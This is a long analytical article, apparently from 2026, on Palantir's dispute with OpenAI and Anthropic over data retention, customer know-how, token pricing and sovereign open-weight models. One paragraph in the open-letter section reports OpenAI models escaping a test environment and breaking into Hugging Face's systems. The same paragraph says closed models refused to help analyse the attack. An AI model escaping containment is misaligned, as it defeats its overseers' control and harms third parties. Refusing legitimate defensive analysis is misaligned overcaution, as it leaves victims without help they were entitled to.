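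Anthropic doesn't include Microsoft in that clause, however, so Kahn has less support for treating the three clouds alike. Even buying through Amazon isn't a guarantee, because Amazon also offers Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself.

Anthropic also made an exception on June 9, four weeks before Kahn's column, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. For these models, it required 30 days' data retention on every platform, including the clouds, and withdrew the zero-retention option. Anthropic explained that some misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work.

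Amazon's cloud business, AWS, blocked requests to the two models unless the customer had agreed to share data with the model's provider. It warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary", according to the announcement quoted in TomAnthony's *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*. Anthropic says in its guidance that data retained through Bedrock stays in Amazon's cloud. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and a bank's lawyers would want to know which applied.

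The exception may not have affected many companies when Kahn wrote. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked AWS on June 12 to withdraw both models from all users because of an American export-control order. But Fable later returned, and Anthropic has applied the same rule to versions 5.1 and 5.2. The rule may also help explain why Palantir's November list of supported models didn't include Fable.

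Customers objected strongly to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and regulated businesses such as banks and law firms couldn't adopt them, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). OpenAI took advantage of this on August 19 by previewing a system that looks for patterns of misuse while the data stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's requirement.

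About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, developed with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that a bank will be able to keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will scan the logs and send any warnings to the bank's staff. Willing's headline was a little premature, because 30 days was still the default in November.

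The episode supports the milder version of Karp's complaint, that companies need to know where their data is and who can see it. Anthropic changed an important protection when it released a better model, and customers had to choose between the protection and the model. But they got most of what they wanted within three months. Large customers evidently have some bargaining power, and they could use that power without buying Palantir's software.

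### Do the labs learn which markets to enter?

A lab can tell that a customer is doing well without reading its prompts, because billing records show how many tokens each customer buys and how quickly the total is growing. OpenAI classes billing information and usage statistics as "system data", separate from the customer content that its contract protects. If a start-up selling a programming tool increased its use of a lab's model tenfold in a year, the lab would know before almost anyone else that programmers were willing to pay for such a tool.

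The labs' research on anonymised conversations could also help them compete with customers. Anthropic says it may anonymise a business customer's data for research or statistics if the contract permits. Research like this could show that lawyers were using Claude more each month without revealing anything about a particular law firm.

David Sacks, who endorsed Karp's interview, accuses Anthropic of doing this systematically. He pointed to Claude Code and Anthropic's products for science, security and law, each of which entered a field where companies were already selling software built on Anthropic's models. "Watch where value is being created, then move in directly," he wrote in a post that Higgins quotes in *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI*. Sacks hosts a podcast with Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist whom Kahn identifies as an early Palantir investor.

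Sacks is right that Anthropic has entered one field after another and now competes with some of its customers. But anyone could see that companies wanted AI tools for programming and law. Anthropic could have chosen the same markets by reading the news, so its list of products doesn't show whether it used private information.

Two more specific accusations come from Palantir's backers.

The venture capitalist Jason Calacanis, an early Palantir backer, alleges that Anthropic used data from Cursor to help develop Claude Code. Cursor is an AI coding assistant that relied heavily on Claude, and Claude Code has since largely eclipsed it. That competition has plainly hurt Cursor, but the claim about data is much weaker because Kahn reports no document or witness to support it. Anthropic also employs plenty of programmers, so it could have tested a coding tool on its own staff.

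Palihapitiya's example is the drug company Eli Lilly. Anthropic formed partnerships with Lilly and other drug makers, then said it would start its own drug development programme. Anthropic describes the programme as a way to improve its tools for scientists, and Kahn says it is unclear whether it would ever sell a drug. This is the weakest of the cases because nobody has shown that Anthropic used what it learned from Lilly, and the two may never compete.

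American government customers have somewhat better protection. In its terms for them, OpenAI promises not to use their content to train models "or otherwise for commercial advantage" without permission. Its standard business contract from May 2025 doesn't include that phrase. A company could ask for it, though a promise about content probably wouldn't stop a lab from looking at its own sales figures.

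### Figma and Anthropic's design tool

The best evidence for Karp comes from Anthropic's partnership with Figma, which makes a popular tool for designing websites and apps. The two companies had worked closely to build Claude into Figma's products as an assistant, according to *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma's board*. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, also sat on Figma's board. He had joined it less than a year earlier, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic CPO Mike Krieger resigned from Figma's board* (2026).

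On April 14, 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic's next model would include design tools that could compete with Figma's main product. Figma disclosed Krieger's resignation from its board the same day. Three days later, Anthropic launched Claude Design. Figma told the securities regulator in its filing that Krieger hadn't left because of any "disagreement", according to *Mike Krieger Exits Figma Board as Anthropic Targets the Canvas* (Anochie, 2026).

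A less friendly account emerged in June. Kahn, summarising another report in The Information, writes that Anthropic had been developing the tool with Figma and Canva, another design company, but Figma pulled out of the launch when it found that the tool competed with its features much more directly than it believed Anthropic had disclosed. At a private event, Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications". Kahn reports no reply from Anthropic.

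The two accounts are compatible, since a director can step down over a conflict of interest without any formal disagreement. Krieger clearly had a conflict, because he was in charge of products at a company that was about to challenge the main product of another company he helped oversee. Directors normally see a company's plans and finances, which reveal far more than its prompts do.

But Field complained that Anthropic had hidden its plans from Figma, which isn't evidence that it took Figma's secrets. Nobody has shown publicly that Krieger passed any on. Field also has an interest here, because his company now competes with Claude Design. The evidence supports little more than Kahn's claim that Anthropic "may" have used its access to build the product.

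If Figma wanted to prove misuse, it could struggle to show where each idea came from. Confidentiality clauses usually exempt anything a company works out for itself. For example, a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for American government customers excludes information that Anthropic "independently developed". When two companies have spent months discussing the same kind of product, it can be hard to tell which ideas were independent.

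Ordinary customers give a lab far less of their know-how than design partners do. A company that a lab might want to compete with should find out what the lab is planning before becoming its design partner, and should probably keep the lab's executives off its board.

### The publishers' complaint

Kahn thinks the best example of labs taking data to build a competing product is in his own industry, the media. The labs trained their models on huge amounts of copyrighted material, and people now ask those models for facts they might otherwise have looked up in a newspaper. He says much the same applies to book publishing, music and fine art.

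Kahn acknowledges that he has an interest here too, but in this case, unlike the others, the labs certainly used the material, and the resulting product often competes with the people who made it. The labs also didn't need a business relationship to get it. Anthropic says it trains on public web pages collected by its crawler, which avoids password-protected pages and respects websites' requests not to be crawled. The company also buys datasets and uses physical texts.

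The publishers' grievance does little to support Karp's argument because it concerns material that was mostly already published, while Karp was talking about private know-how that customers hand over when they use a model. A business customer also has a contract that forbids training on its data, unlike a newspaper whose articles a crawler collected.

### Nadella's worry, and the labs' answer

Satya Nadella argues that a company should be able to change models without losing its expertise, which applies even if the labs keep their promises. He told an audience at Stanford in July that he wasn't sure how a company could keep its value, let alone create more, if it was "just a consumer of a foundation model".

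Suppose a bank's staff spend a year correcting an AI agent that assesses loans. Their corrections contain a lot of the bank's expertise. If the corrections are stored in a memory that only the lab's software can use, the bank will lose them when it changes supplier, even if nobody at the lab has ever looked at them. This makes the bank dependent on the lab. For most companies, such dependence seems a more realistic danger than theft, and contracts that ban training don't prevent it.

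Nadella has his own reasons to raise this concern. Microsoft has been a big backer of OpenAI, but it also sells software that AI may help customers replace, as Starbucks plans to do. Higgins describes Microsoft as struggling to stay at the forefront. A customer that kept its expertise separate from any one lab's model would still need software to hold it, and Microsoft would want to provide that software.

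The unnamed lab insider who dismissed "Karpian theatrics" in July also said Karp "does well talking his own book", meaning promoting his own business. The closest either lab came to a public reply was in September, when Anthropic said it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". That clearly answers the question about training, but it doesn't address Sacks's complaint about markets or Field's about candour.

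### What could a lab learn from Palantir?

AIP's requests to a model such as Claude describe some of the customer's objects and permitted actions, like the airline's "swap aircraft". Someone who read thousands of these requests could work out which objects and actions airlines need and how Palantir words its instructions to a model. That would help a lab build its own shared description of a business, as OpenAI is doing with Frontier.

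The labs' standard terms rule out using the requests this way. Palantir can also send many of the requests through a cloud provider, or use open-weight models that it hosts itself. And the requests wouldn't include the program that checks whether the replacement plane is airworthy, or the connections that send the change back to the airline's systems.

The labs can learn a great deal about Palantir without stealing anything, so they hardly need customers' requests. Palantir publishes detailed documentation of the Ontology. OpenAI has agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, and OpenAI's engineers can ask customers what they like and dislike about Palantir's software.

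The labs can also use what they learn much more easily than they could with a grain trader or an aircraft maker. Kahn's examples of safe companies are Archer-Daniels-Midland, which trades and processes crops, and Boeing. Even if a lab learned everything Archer-Daniels-Midland knows about the corn market, it would still need grain elevators, processing plants and farmers willing to sell to it. To compete with Boeing, it would need factories and years of safety approvals.

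A lab already has the programmers, computing power and customers it needs to compete with a software company. Its own models make the programming cheaper. It can also run those models at cost in its product, while a competitor that builds on them pays the full price for tokens. Knowing which features buyers value is therefore worth much more to a lab when its own customer sells software.

Palantir is less exposed than Figma. Much of its know-how is about fitting its software to individual customers, and a lab can't copy its military approvals or its installed systems from a description. But Palantir sells software, and both labs are moving towards its market.

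The contracts may become a problem for companies in this position. Under the government version of its commercial terms, Anthropic bars customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service" without its approval, and it does not promise in return to stay out of their markets. OpenAI bars customers only from using its models' output to develop competing AI models. Palantir has presumably negotiated its own terms. But each time Anthropic launches a product in a new field, more of the software companies that depend on Claude could find themselves building a competing product.

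## Can Palantir win by offering models that customers own instead of tokens they rent?

A company that worries about a lab entering its market can stop sending the lab its requests and run an open-weight model on its own machines. Palantir also recommends this to hospitals, builders and armies, and sells it as "sovereign AI". Its argument is partly about know-how, but Karp's first complaint was about price.

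### Why sell something valuable by the unit?

Karp asked on CNBC why the labs charge for tokens instead of taking a share of the gain. He also claimed that they charge roughly three times what they should, according to SmarterX's *Palantir's CEO Just Declared War on the Frontier AI Labs*, which mentions no calculation behind the figure.

Kahn's comparison with electricity is a good answer to Karp's suggestion that charging by the unit shows a lack of confidence. A hospital would pay almost anything to keep its operating theatres lit, but it pays an ordinary rate because competition or regulation limits what the supplier can charge. Competition also limits what the labs can charge. If OpenAI demanded 30% of a billion-dollar gain, the customer could buy tokens from Anthropic or Google for a tiny fraction of that.

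Tokens are less like electricity in what the customer gets. A kilowatt-hour does the same work whoever supplies it, so a factory can forecast its bill. One model may need several times as many tokens as another for the same task, and an agent that gives up after 100 steps can cost as much as one that finishes. Buying tokens is more like hiring a contractor by the hour, which plenty of people do knowing they may pay for slow or useless work.

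Kahn's other reply is that charging by results would worsen Karp's worry about know-how. He adds that companies usually hand over whole tasks only when they don't consider them central. But he also says many consulting firms selling AI services are starting to charge by value, so some customers evidently accept the arrangement.

### Who pays when the agent fails?

Suppose the pump maker from the earlier example receives 10,000 warranty claims a month and spends $6 of staff time on each. A supplier offers an AI agent that settles the claims it can and passes the rest to staff. The pump maker can pay for tokens at about $1 per claim, pay a subscription of $20,000 a month, or pay 40% of the staff costs the agent saves.

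The table shows how much better or worse off the pump maker would be each month after paying the supplier. The figures are invented.

| How the pump maker pays | Agent settles 80% of claims | Agent settles 10% of claims | Agent settles 80% but uses three times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the token | $38,000 better off | $4,000 worse off | $18,000 better off |
| Fixed subscription | $28,000 better off | $14,000 worse off | $28,000 better off |
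| 40% of savings | $28,800 better off | $3,600 better off | $28,800 better off |

If the pump maker pays by the token, it gains the most when the agent works well, but it bears the risk of failure and of heavy use. A subscription removes the risk of heavy use but makes failure more expensive. Giving the supplier a share of the savings instead moves all the risk of loss to the supplier. If the supplier spent 50 cents on computing for each claim, it would spend $5,000 in the bad month and earn $2,400.

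Palantir's usual contracts are most like the subscription, so its customers bear more of the risk of failure than Karp's talk of value suggests, although cheap pilots reduce that risk. Palantir may bear some of the risk of heavy use. A summary of its second-quarter call in StatementDog's *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) says rising cloud-hosting costs are reducing its gross margin in the short term.

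Kahn is right that a supplier that takes a share of the savings needs to know more than a seller of tokens does. In this example, it needs to know how many claims the staff handled before, what they cost and how many the agent settled. It also needs to know what the company paid out, because an agent that approved every claim would save staff time but give away too many pumps.

But those are monthly totals, which an accountant could supply. A competitor would learn more from how the pump maker decides which claims to pay, and the agent needs that information no matter how the customer is charged. Charging by results probably adds less risk than Kahn implies, at least for routine work like this.

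### The backlash over AI bills

In early June, Karp told Palantir's customers that they would be foolish to buy directly from the labs. "You're gonna go home feeling poorer," he said, according to The Information's *Palantir CEO Pounces On Anthropic Spending Backlash* (2026). Companies were already complaining about their AI bills. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Model, Closed Environment*, and Zhao reported that some large American companies had started turning to cheaper Chinese models.

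The Next Web's *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* pointed out that companies' AI bills were rising even though token prices were falling. Agents are a likely reason. If token prices halve but a company replaces a chatbot with an agent that uses ten times as many tokens, its bill rises fivefold.

The labs noticed the complaints. Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial news site that published Zhao's article, reported on June 11 that OpenAI was considering large cuts to its token prices. Three weeks later, the site described Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 as good value for money.

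Palantir isn't cheap either. Palantir (2026) told investors in November that its 20 largest customers had paid it an average of $146 million each over the previous 12 months, 76% more than a year earlier. It also described a home-appliance company that went from a $1 million pilot to a contract worth $15 million a year within about two quarters. Palantir presents these figures as evidence of how much customers value its software, and they may well be, but a lab could make the same argument about a customer whose token bill had risen as fast.

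Shyam Sankar argued on the same call that the labs are wrong to focus on making individual office workers more productive, because a company earns its return from whole workflows. For the pump maker, a clerk who reads warranty claims twice as fast saves little if each claim then waits a week for an engineer to inspect the pump. Sankar made an exception for programming, where he thinks the worker and the workflow are the same thing.

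His example was the insurer AIG. Anthropic's share prospectus describes how AIG automated the underwriting of complex commercial insurance, and Sankar said the entire workflow runs in AIP. If so, AIG is the kind of specific example that Karp left out in June when he claimed that most of what Anthropic talks about runs on Palantir. It also suggests that Palantir can do well when its customers rent tokens, since AIG was presumably using Claude.

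### What Palantir offers instead

Palantir and Nvidia announced their partnership on June 29. Palantir's Sovereign AI Operating System combines AIP, Foundry, Apollo and the Ontology with Nvidia's Nemotron models. An agency can run a Nemotron model on its own Nvidia-powered machines and can keep them disconnected from outside networks. The agency can train the model on its own data and keeps "full ownership of the resulting models", according to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*.

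Nemotron suits Palantir's American customers partly because it is American. Many organisations don't want to use Chinese open models or aren't allowed to, according to Constellation Research's *Palantir, Nvidia bring Nemotron open models to sovereign AI*, which describes Nemotron as one of the leading American alternatives.

In its nine-point statement of June 30, Palantir also told institutions to stop rewarding staff for using tokens, because this encourages throwaway scripts instead of solid software.

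In the same statement, Palantir warned institutions not to lose control of their model weights. But a company that uses Claude or GPT in the ordinary way has no weights of its own, because Anthropic and OpenAI trained those models and own them. The warning makes sense only for a company that has trained a model on its own records, which Palantir wants to help companies do.

Palantir defines sovereignty more broadly than this. On the second-quarter call, Ryan Taylor said that companies want to own "the operational definition of the data, logic, actions, and security" of their business (CX Today, 2026). Sankar added that the records AI systems produce as they work, including their reasoning, are probably worth more than the company's original data. The warranty agent's records, for example, would show which claims it could not settle and how staff settled them.

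Sovereignty can include relying on partners. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines it for countries as a range of strategies for making independent decisions, "rather than literal autarky". Palantir quoted an executive at the health-services company Optum Serve who similarly said that a company should protect what sets it apart and find partners for the rest. A customer could therefore seek sovereignty and still rely on Palantir.

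### The open letter

On July 24, Palantir joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others in signing an open letter in favour of open-weight models. More than 270 organisations had signed by August 3, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that companies should save the most advanced models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialised ones for everything else. They also argue that open models protect customers from being locked in to one supplier. They concede that developers can't control a model after releasing its weights, but want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

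Most signatories had a commercial reason to sign. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. Palantir needs a good supply of models that no rival controls. It also sells an application layer, and the letter asks policymakers to consider how "strong application layers" can spread sovereign AI. OpenAI and Google signed too, although they mostly sell closed models. Anthropic hadn't signed when Axios reported on the letter on July 27, and it isn't on the August list. Amodei argues that powerful open models are dangerous because nobody can withdraw them.

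An incident that month gave the signatories a good example. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Commercial closed models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse records of the attack, a problem that cheaper tokens wouldn't have solved, so the company used open models that it could run itself.

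### How a company trains its own model

Post-training takes a model that already reads and writes well and adapts it to a narrower job. The pump maker could do this for its warranty claims in six steps.

1. **Collect examples.** The company gathers 50,000 past claims, with each customer's letter, the pump's service history and the decision that staff reached. If it uses Palantir, the Ontology already links these records.
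2. **Set some aside.** Engineers remove claims that staff later decided differently, then lock away 2,000 of the most recent ones for testing. The model must never see these in training, or it could score well by remembering the answers.
3. **Measure the starting point.** They run the untrained open model on the 2,000 test claims. They should also run the best rented model, with clear instructions and a few examples.
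4. **Train.** Software gives the open model a claim and compares its answer with the staff's decision. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely, and repeats this across the remaining examples. For tasks with many steps, engineers may instead let the model make several attempts and use a program to score them, so that training favours whatever worked.
5. **Test again.** The engineers save copies of the model as training proceeds and run each on the test claims. They need to count different mistakes separately, because refusing a hospital's valid claim may cost far more than paying for one pump too many.
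6. **Use it and repeat.** Staff check some of the model's decisions, and their corrections become new examples. When a better open model comes out, the engineers can train that one on the same records.

A small model can beat a much larger one this way because the job is narrow. The larger model may have been trained on far more subjects, but not on how this company treats a pump that a customer has repaired with unofficial parts. The small model also needs less computing for each claim, which makes it cheaper and usually faster.

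One drawback is that the model will copy the staff's bad habits along with their good ones. Another is that if the company changes its warranty policy, thousands of its examples become wrong, whereas a company that rents a general model may only have to rewrite a paragraph of instructions.

Sankar said Palantir is building tools to automate more of this cycle, from training and testing to deployment. If the tools work, small companies with no machine-learning staff could train models too.

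### What do the reported results leave out?

The table shows the results of the five cases Palantir described on its November call, and what Palantir compared each result with. A model's parameters are its weights, and their number is a rough measure of the model's size.

| Organisation | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| L3Harris | Better performance in under 48 hours, and 95% lower costs in preliminary results | An unnamed frontier model |
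| Nvidia | Its smallest model beat its largest "by a large gap" | Nvidia's own largest model |
| McCarthy Building Companies | Better than "frontier performance" at sorting queries and drafting text for subcontractors, with an expected saving of 30,000 hours a year | Unnamed frontier models |
| Tampa General, a hospital | Performance up 7% and responses 22 times faster | Not stated |
| US Indo-Pacific Command | A model with 30 billion parameters did better at a military task | GPT-5.6 Sol, to which Sankar attributed 3 trillion parameters |

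L3Harris is the most impressive case and one of the vaguest. Taylor used the word "preliminary", but when Sankar repeated the figure a few minutes later, he said L3Harris had "realized" the saving. Neither named the task, and beating a frontier model at diagnosing radar faults would be a much bigger achievement than beating it at sorting documents into five categories. They didn't name the frontier model either, so it could have been an old one.

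They also didn't define better performance, which could mean accuracy, speed or staff preference, and they didn't explain which costs fell by 95%. For example, if L3Harris's token bill fell from $1 million to $50,000 but the company spent an additional $950,000 on engineers, machines and Palantir's software, it would save nothing overall.

How much help the frontier model had also matters. The earlier test on business data showed that even a short explanation can make a frontier model much more accurate. A company that trains a small model on thousands of its own records but gives the frontier model only a question with no explanation will naturally prefer the small one.

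For the military exercise, we at least know that the comparison was with GPT-5.6, though OpenAI has since released newer models. But the result may matter less than it seems, because the command wanted a model for small machines with no network connection. Soldiers couldn't have reached OpenAI's servers from those machines anyway, so an open model only has to be good enough for that setting.

McCarthy's 30,000 hours is a forecast, equal to the work of about 15 full-time staff. That is useful but modest, though Sankar thinks the larger benefit is that the company can now handle many more queries.

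Palantir gave investors all five of these accounts of its customers and partners. They are still broadly believable because post-training is established and often works well on narrow tasks. But they don't show how many of a company's tasks are narrow enough for this to work well.

### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Palantir's government customers mostly can't use Chinese models, so the six-month gap is more relevant to them. Nemotron is also American, so it must be at least that far behind on Raschka's measure.

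Sankar argued that most of the valuable problems language models can solve don't need the most advanced model. This seems right for much office work, such as handling a warranty claim, where a model six months behind the best is hardly a disadvantage. But frontier models still attract customers when the task is hard enough, as the American government's use of Mythos showed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap that could leave a defender with an open model outmatched by an attacker with a better one.

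Falling prices are a bigger problem for Palantir's argument about cost. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold each year. At that rate, a price three times what Karp considers fair would fall to his fair level in about five months. A 20-fold reduction, equivalent to L3Harris's 95% saving, would take about 14 months.

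So a company that waited and rented a model once it became cheap enough might save about as much without training anything. This comparison is rough, because benchmarks differ from L3Harris's own work and companies that always want the newest model don't get the full benefit of falling prices. Some of the fall also comes from cheap open models, and a company that owns its model can retrain a better open one when it appears. But a customer who chooses Palantir only to save on tokens may see that advantage shrink before the contract ends.

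### What if a government withdraws the model?

Owning a model protects a customer from losing access to it, which lower prices can't do. In 2026 the American government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Kahn noted, and its export controls also took Claude Fable 5 offline for a time. A German factory that relied on one of these models for planning could have suddenly lost it. If the factory had downloaded an open model, it would still have a working copy. Amodei objects to open weights because nobody can take them back, but a foreign customer might want them for that reason.

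The supply of new open models is less secure. The best open models are Chinese, and Kahn cited a Reuters report that China was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, including future ones. The factory could keep the models it had already downloaded, but it might have to choose its next one from the American models, which are further behind.

Palantir is American, which weakens its pitch to foreign governments. Writing for theCUBE Research, Amit Eyal Govrin, whose own company sells advice on sovereign AI, rates the Nvidia partnership highly for keeping data and operations under the customer's control. But he warns that the legal protection it offers is "U.S. sovereignty", and that a German ministry should check this before buying. The Next Web reported that a French intelligence service had already dropped Palantir for a French supplier, and that Germany's military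 had avoided close ties with it.

Most companies have less to lose by renting a model instead of owning one. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, thinks ownership matters mainly to government, defence, critical infrastructure and other regulated industries, and that a team writing marketing campaigns needn't worry about it as much. Palantir already has many customers in those sectors, so it may not need to persuade other companies.

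### Does the customer still depend on Palantir?

A customer that owns a model can copy it to another machine and run it without Palantir's permission. The customer still licenses AIP, Foundry, Apollo and the software behind the Ontology. Govrin calls this arrangement a "real upgrade" over renting a closed model through a closed platform, but says it falls short of Karp's promise that customers will own the means of production. The Nvidia partnership also ties the customer to Nvidia's chips.

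Sankar made the same point more sharply, apparently without meaning to. He told investors that "the specific post-trained model is a commodity item" and that the lasting value lies in the process that keeps feeding it new records, retraining it and testing it. That process runs on Palantir's software, while the customer owns the model, which Palantir considers easy to replace.

Suppose the pump maker left Palantir and took its warranty model with it. The model would work well at first but gradually become outdated as new pumps and rules were introduced. The company would need another way to collect corrections and retrain it. If the model had been trained to carry out decisions through Palantir's actions, engineers would probably have to adapt it to another system. The pump maker would also lose the links between claims, pumps and service records that produced the training examples, unless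 it had rebuilt them.

Nvidia's experience suggests that those links matter. "We couldn't have started this process until we built the workflows in Palantir," it said in a statement that Taylor read out. As Palantir's partner, Nvidia had good reason to praise it, but Nvidia also employs some of the world's best machine-learning engineers. If Nvidia found the preparation harder than the training, most companies will too.

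British critics have raised a similar question about the National Health Service. In 2023, NHS England awarded a Palantir-led group a contract worth up to £330 million for a data platform. Palantir can't sell the NHS's data or train AI on it. But International Policy Digest argues that the real test is whether the NHS could leave "without severe institutional disruption". By that test, a customer could own all its data and model weights and still be unable to leave without such disruption.

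Other companies can also offer this kind of ownership. Databricks, Together AI and Fireworks AI, which also signed the open letter, sell tools for adapting and running open models. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* covers rival offers from Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. L3Harris's 48-hour training job counts against Palantir, because work that can be done so quickly is hard to protect from competitors. Palantir's advantage has to come from the years of work spent organizing the records beforehand, and from customers, such as armies, that few of those rivals can serve as well.

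Customers seem to be keeping their options open for now. Dave Glazer, Palantir's chief financial officer, said that several sovereign AI deals worth at least $10 million each were shorter than usual, although he expects later ones to be longer and larger. A buyer could use a short first contract to find out how much it really owns. Before renewing, it could ask for the weights, training examples and tests in ordinary file formats, then have its own engineers retrain the model on another company's software.

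## What do Palantir's results and share price show so far?

Palantir's revenue shows no sign yet that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking its business. The table gives its quarterly revenue and the growth over the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Total revenue | US commercial | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.18 billion (+63%) | $397 million (+121%) | $486 million (+52%) |
| Q4 2025 | $1.41 billion (+70%) | $507 million (+137%) | $570 million (+66%) |
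| Q1 2026 | $1.63 billion (+85%) | $595 million (+133%) | $687 million (+84%) |
| Q2 2026 | $1.94 billion (+93%) | $764 million (+149%) | $809 million (+90%) |
| Q3 2026 | $2.31 billion (+96%) | $984 million (+148%) | $953 million (+96%) |

The share of Palantir's revenue from American companies, the customers the labs are trying hardest to win, rose from about a third to 43% over the year. Business abroad is much weaker. Commercial revenue outside the United States was $184 million in the latest quarter, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), only $2 million more than in the quarter before.

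Palantir expects revenue of about $2.65 billion in the fourth quarter, up 88%. Its full-year forecast implies more than $1.2 billion from American companies in that quarter, so the company expects no sharp slowdown before the end of 2026.

But revenue is a late indicator, because most of a quarter's revenue comes from contracts that customers signed earlier. If an insurer chose OpenAI over Palantir in September, Palantir's third-quarter revenue would look the same, and the loss would show up in 2027.

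### Existing customers are spending more

Net dollar retention compares what existing customers pay now with what the same customers paid a year earlier. A figure above 100% means they are spending more overall. Palantir's figure was 134% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. It rose to 157% in the second quarter of 2026 and 165% in the third.

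Retention of 165% is very high, and hard to reconcile with customers leaving in large numbers, but a few could still have left. Suppose ten customers each paid $1 million last year, and one has since left for an AI lab. If the other nine now pay $1.83 million each, retention is still 165%.

Palantir is also still adding customers, but its revenue is growing faster. It had 686 American commercial customers at the end of September, 29% more than a year earlier, while average revenue per customer rose 88%. Its 20 largest customers overall bring in about two-fifths of revenue, much as they did in 2025.

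Some of the growth comes from pilots that turned into large contracts within months. Ryan Taylor gave four examples on the November results call, which 6ix transcribed.

| Customer | Pilot | Later contract, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial materials company | Nearly $3 million | $29 million |
| Athletic company | $1.6 million | About $21 million |
| Home-appliance company | $1 million | $15 million |
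| Apparel company | $2.5 million | $11.5 million |

All four started their pilots in 2026, so they chose Palantir when they could already have hired a lab's engineers. Taylor picked successes, so the examples don't show how many pilots ended without a contract.

### Why did new contracts grow so slowly?

The weakest number in the November results was total contract value, the full potential value of the contracts signed in the quarter, which rose only 6% to $2.9 billion. For contracts with American companies, it rose 11% to $1.46 billion, after growing 153% the quarter before. Louie DiPalma, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, called that the slowest growth since 2023, according to MarketWatch's *Here's why Palantir's stock is down despite a 'bombastic' quarter* (2026).

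This measure varies widely from quarter to quarter because Palantir counts a contract's full value in the quarter the customer signs. According to StatementDog's transcript, one technology company signed a three-year deal worth nearly $370 million in the second quarter. Without that deal, the quarter's growth would have been about 109% instead of 153%.

The third quarter was also being compared with a record one. A year earlier, Palantir's total contract value had risen 151% and beaten its previous record by nearly $500 million, according to Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. American companies signed $5.96 billion of contracts in the year to June 2026, 117% more than in the year before. In the year to September they signed $6.11 billion, but growth was only 62%. Growth fell even though the total hardly changed, because the record quarter had moved into the comparison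 year.

A strong comparison period doesn't fully explain the decline, because signings also fell by 31% from the second quarter to the third, or by about 17% without the $370 million deal. The next table compares the value of new American commercial contracts with Palantir's revenue from American companies in the same quarter.

| Quarter | New contracts | Revenue | Contracts signed per dollar of revenue |
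|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.31 billion | $397 million | $3.30 |
| Q4 2025 | $1.34 billion | $507 million | $2.60 |
| Q1 2026 | $1.18 billion | $595 million | $2.00 |
| Q2 2026 | $2.13 billion | $764 million | $2.80 |
| Q3 2026 | $1.46 billion | $984 million | $1.50 |

Palantir is still signing more new business than it records as revenue, but the gap has more than halved in a year. If revenue keeps rising by at least a fifth each quarter and signings stay flat, revenue will overtake signings in 2027. After that, Palantir's revenue growth would have to slow unless it signed more business.

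Palantir's signed contracts show a similar pattern. Their total remaining value was $13.4 billion at the end of September, up 55% from a year earlier but only about 2% from the previous quarter. Excluding contracts that customers can cancel freely, the value stayed at about $4.9 billion. That is less than six months' revenue at the rate Palantir expects for the fourth quarter.

Shorter contracts, which Glazer mentioned for several of the large sovereign AI deals, are the most reassuring explanation. For example, the new contracts from the four pilots are together worth $76.5 million a year, so they add $76.5 million to total contract value if each lasts one year, but $382.5 million if each lasts five. First-year revenue is the same either way. Customers on short contracts also have to renew sooner, which would raise total contract value again.

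Contracts seem to have already been getting shorter in the second quarter. Taylor said that American commercial contract value had grown 271% "on a dollar-weighted duration basis", compared with 153% without the adjustment. The adjustment probably converts contract values to yearly amounts. If so, the average contract was about a third shorter than a year before. One software company's $15 million deal lasted only five months.

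The threat of competition from the labs is harder to test. Palantir's best evidence against it is a contest Shyam Sankar described in August. A large Silicon Valley company set a frontier lab and its deployment team against Palantir's engineers. According to Sankar, the lab delivered nothing of value and was "shown the door", and Palantir won a contract worth $10 million a year.

Sankar said the only difference was Palantir's software and engineers, but the two teams also worked on different problems. The lab tried to automate the handling of support tickets, while Palantir built agents that suggested changes to marketing, packaging and prices for each of the company's own customers. Choosing the better problem is a skill, and perhaps the one that matters most to a buyer, but the comparison doesn't show which team would do the same job better. Palantir also has no reason to tell investors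 about contests it lost.

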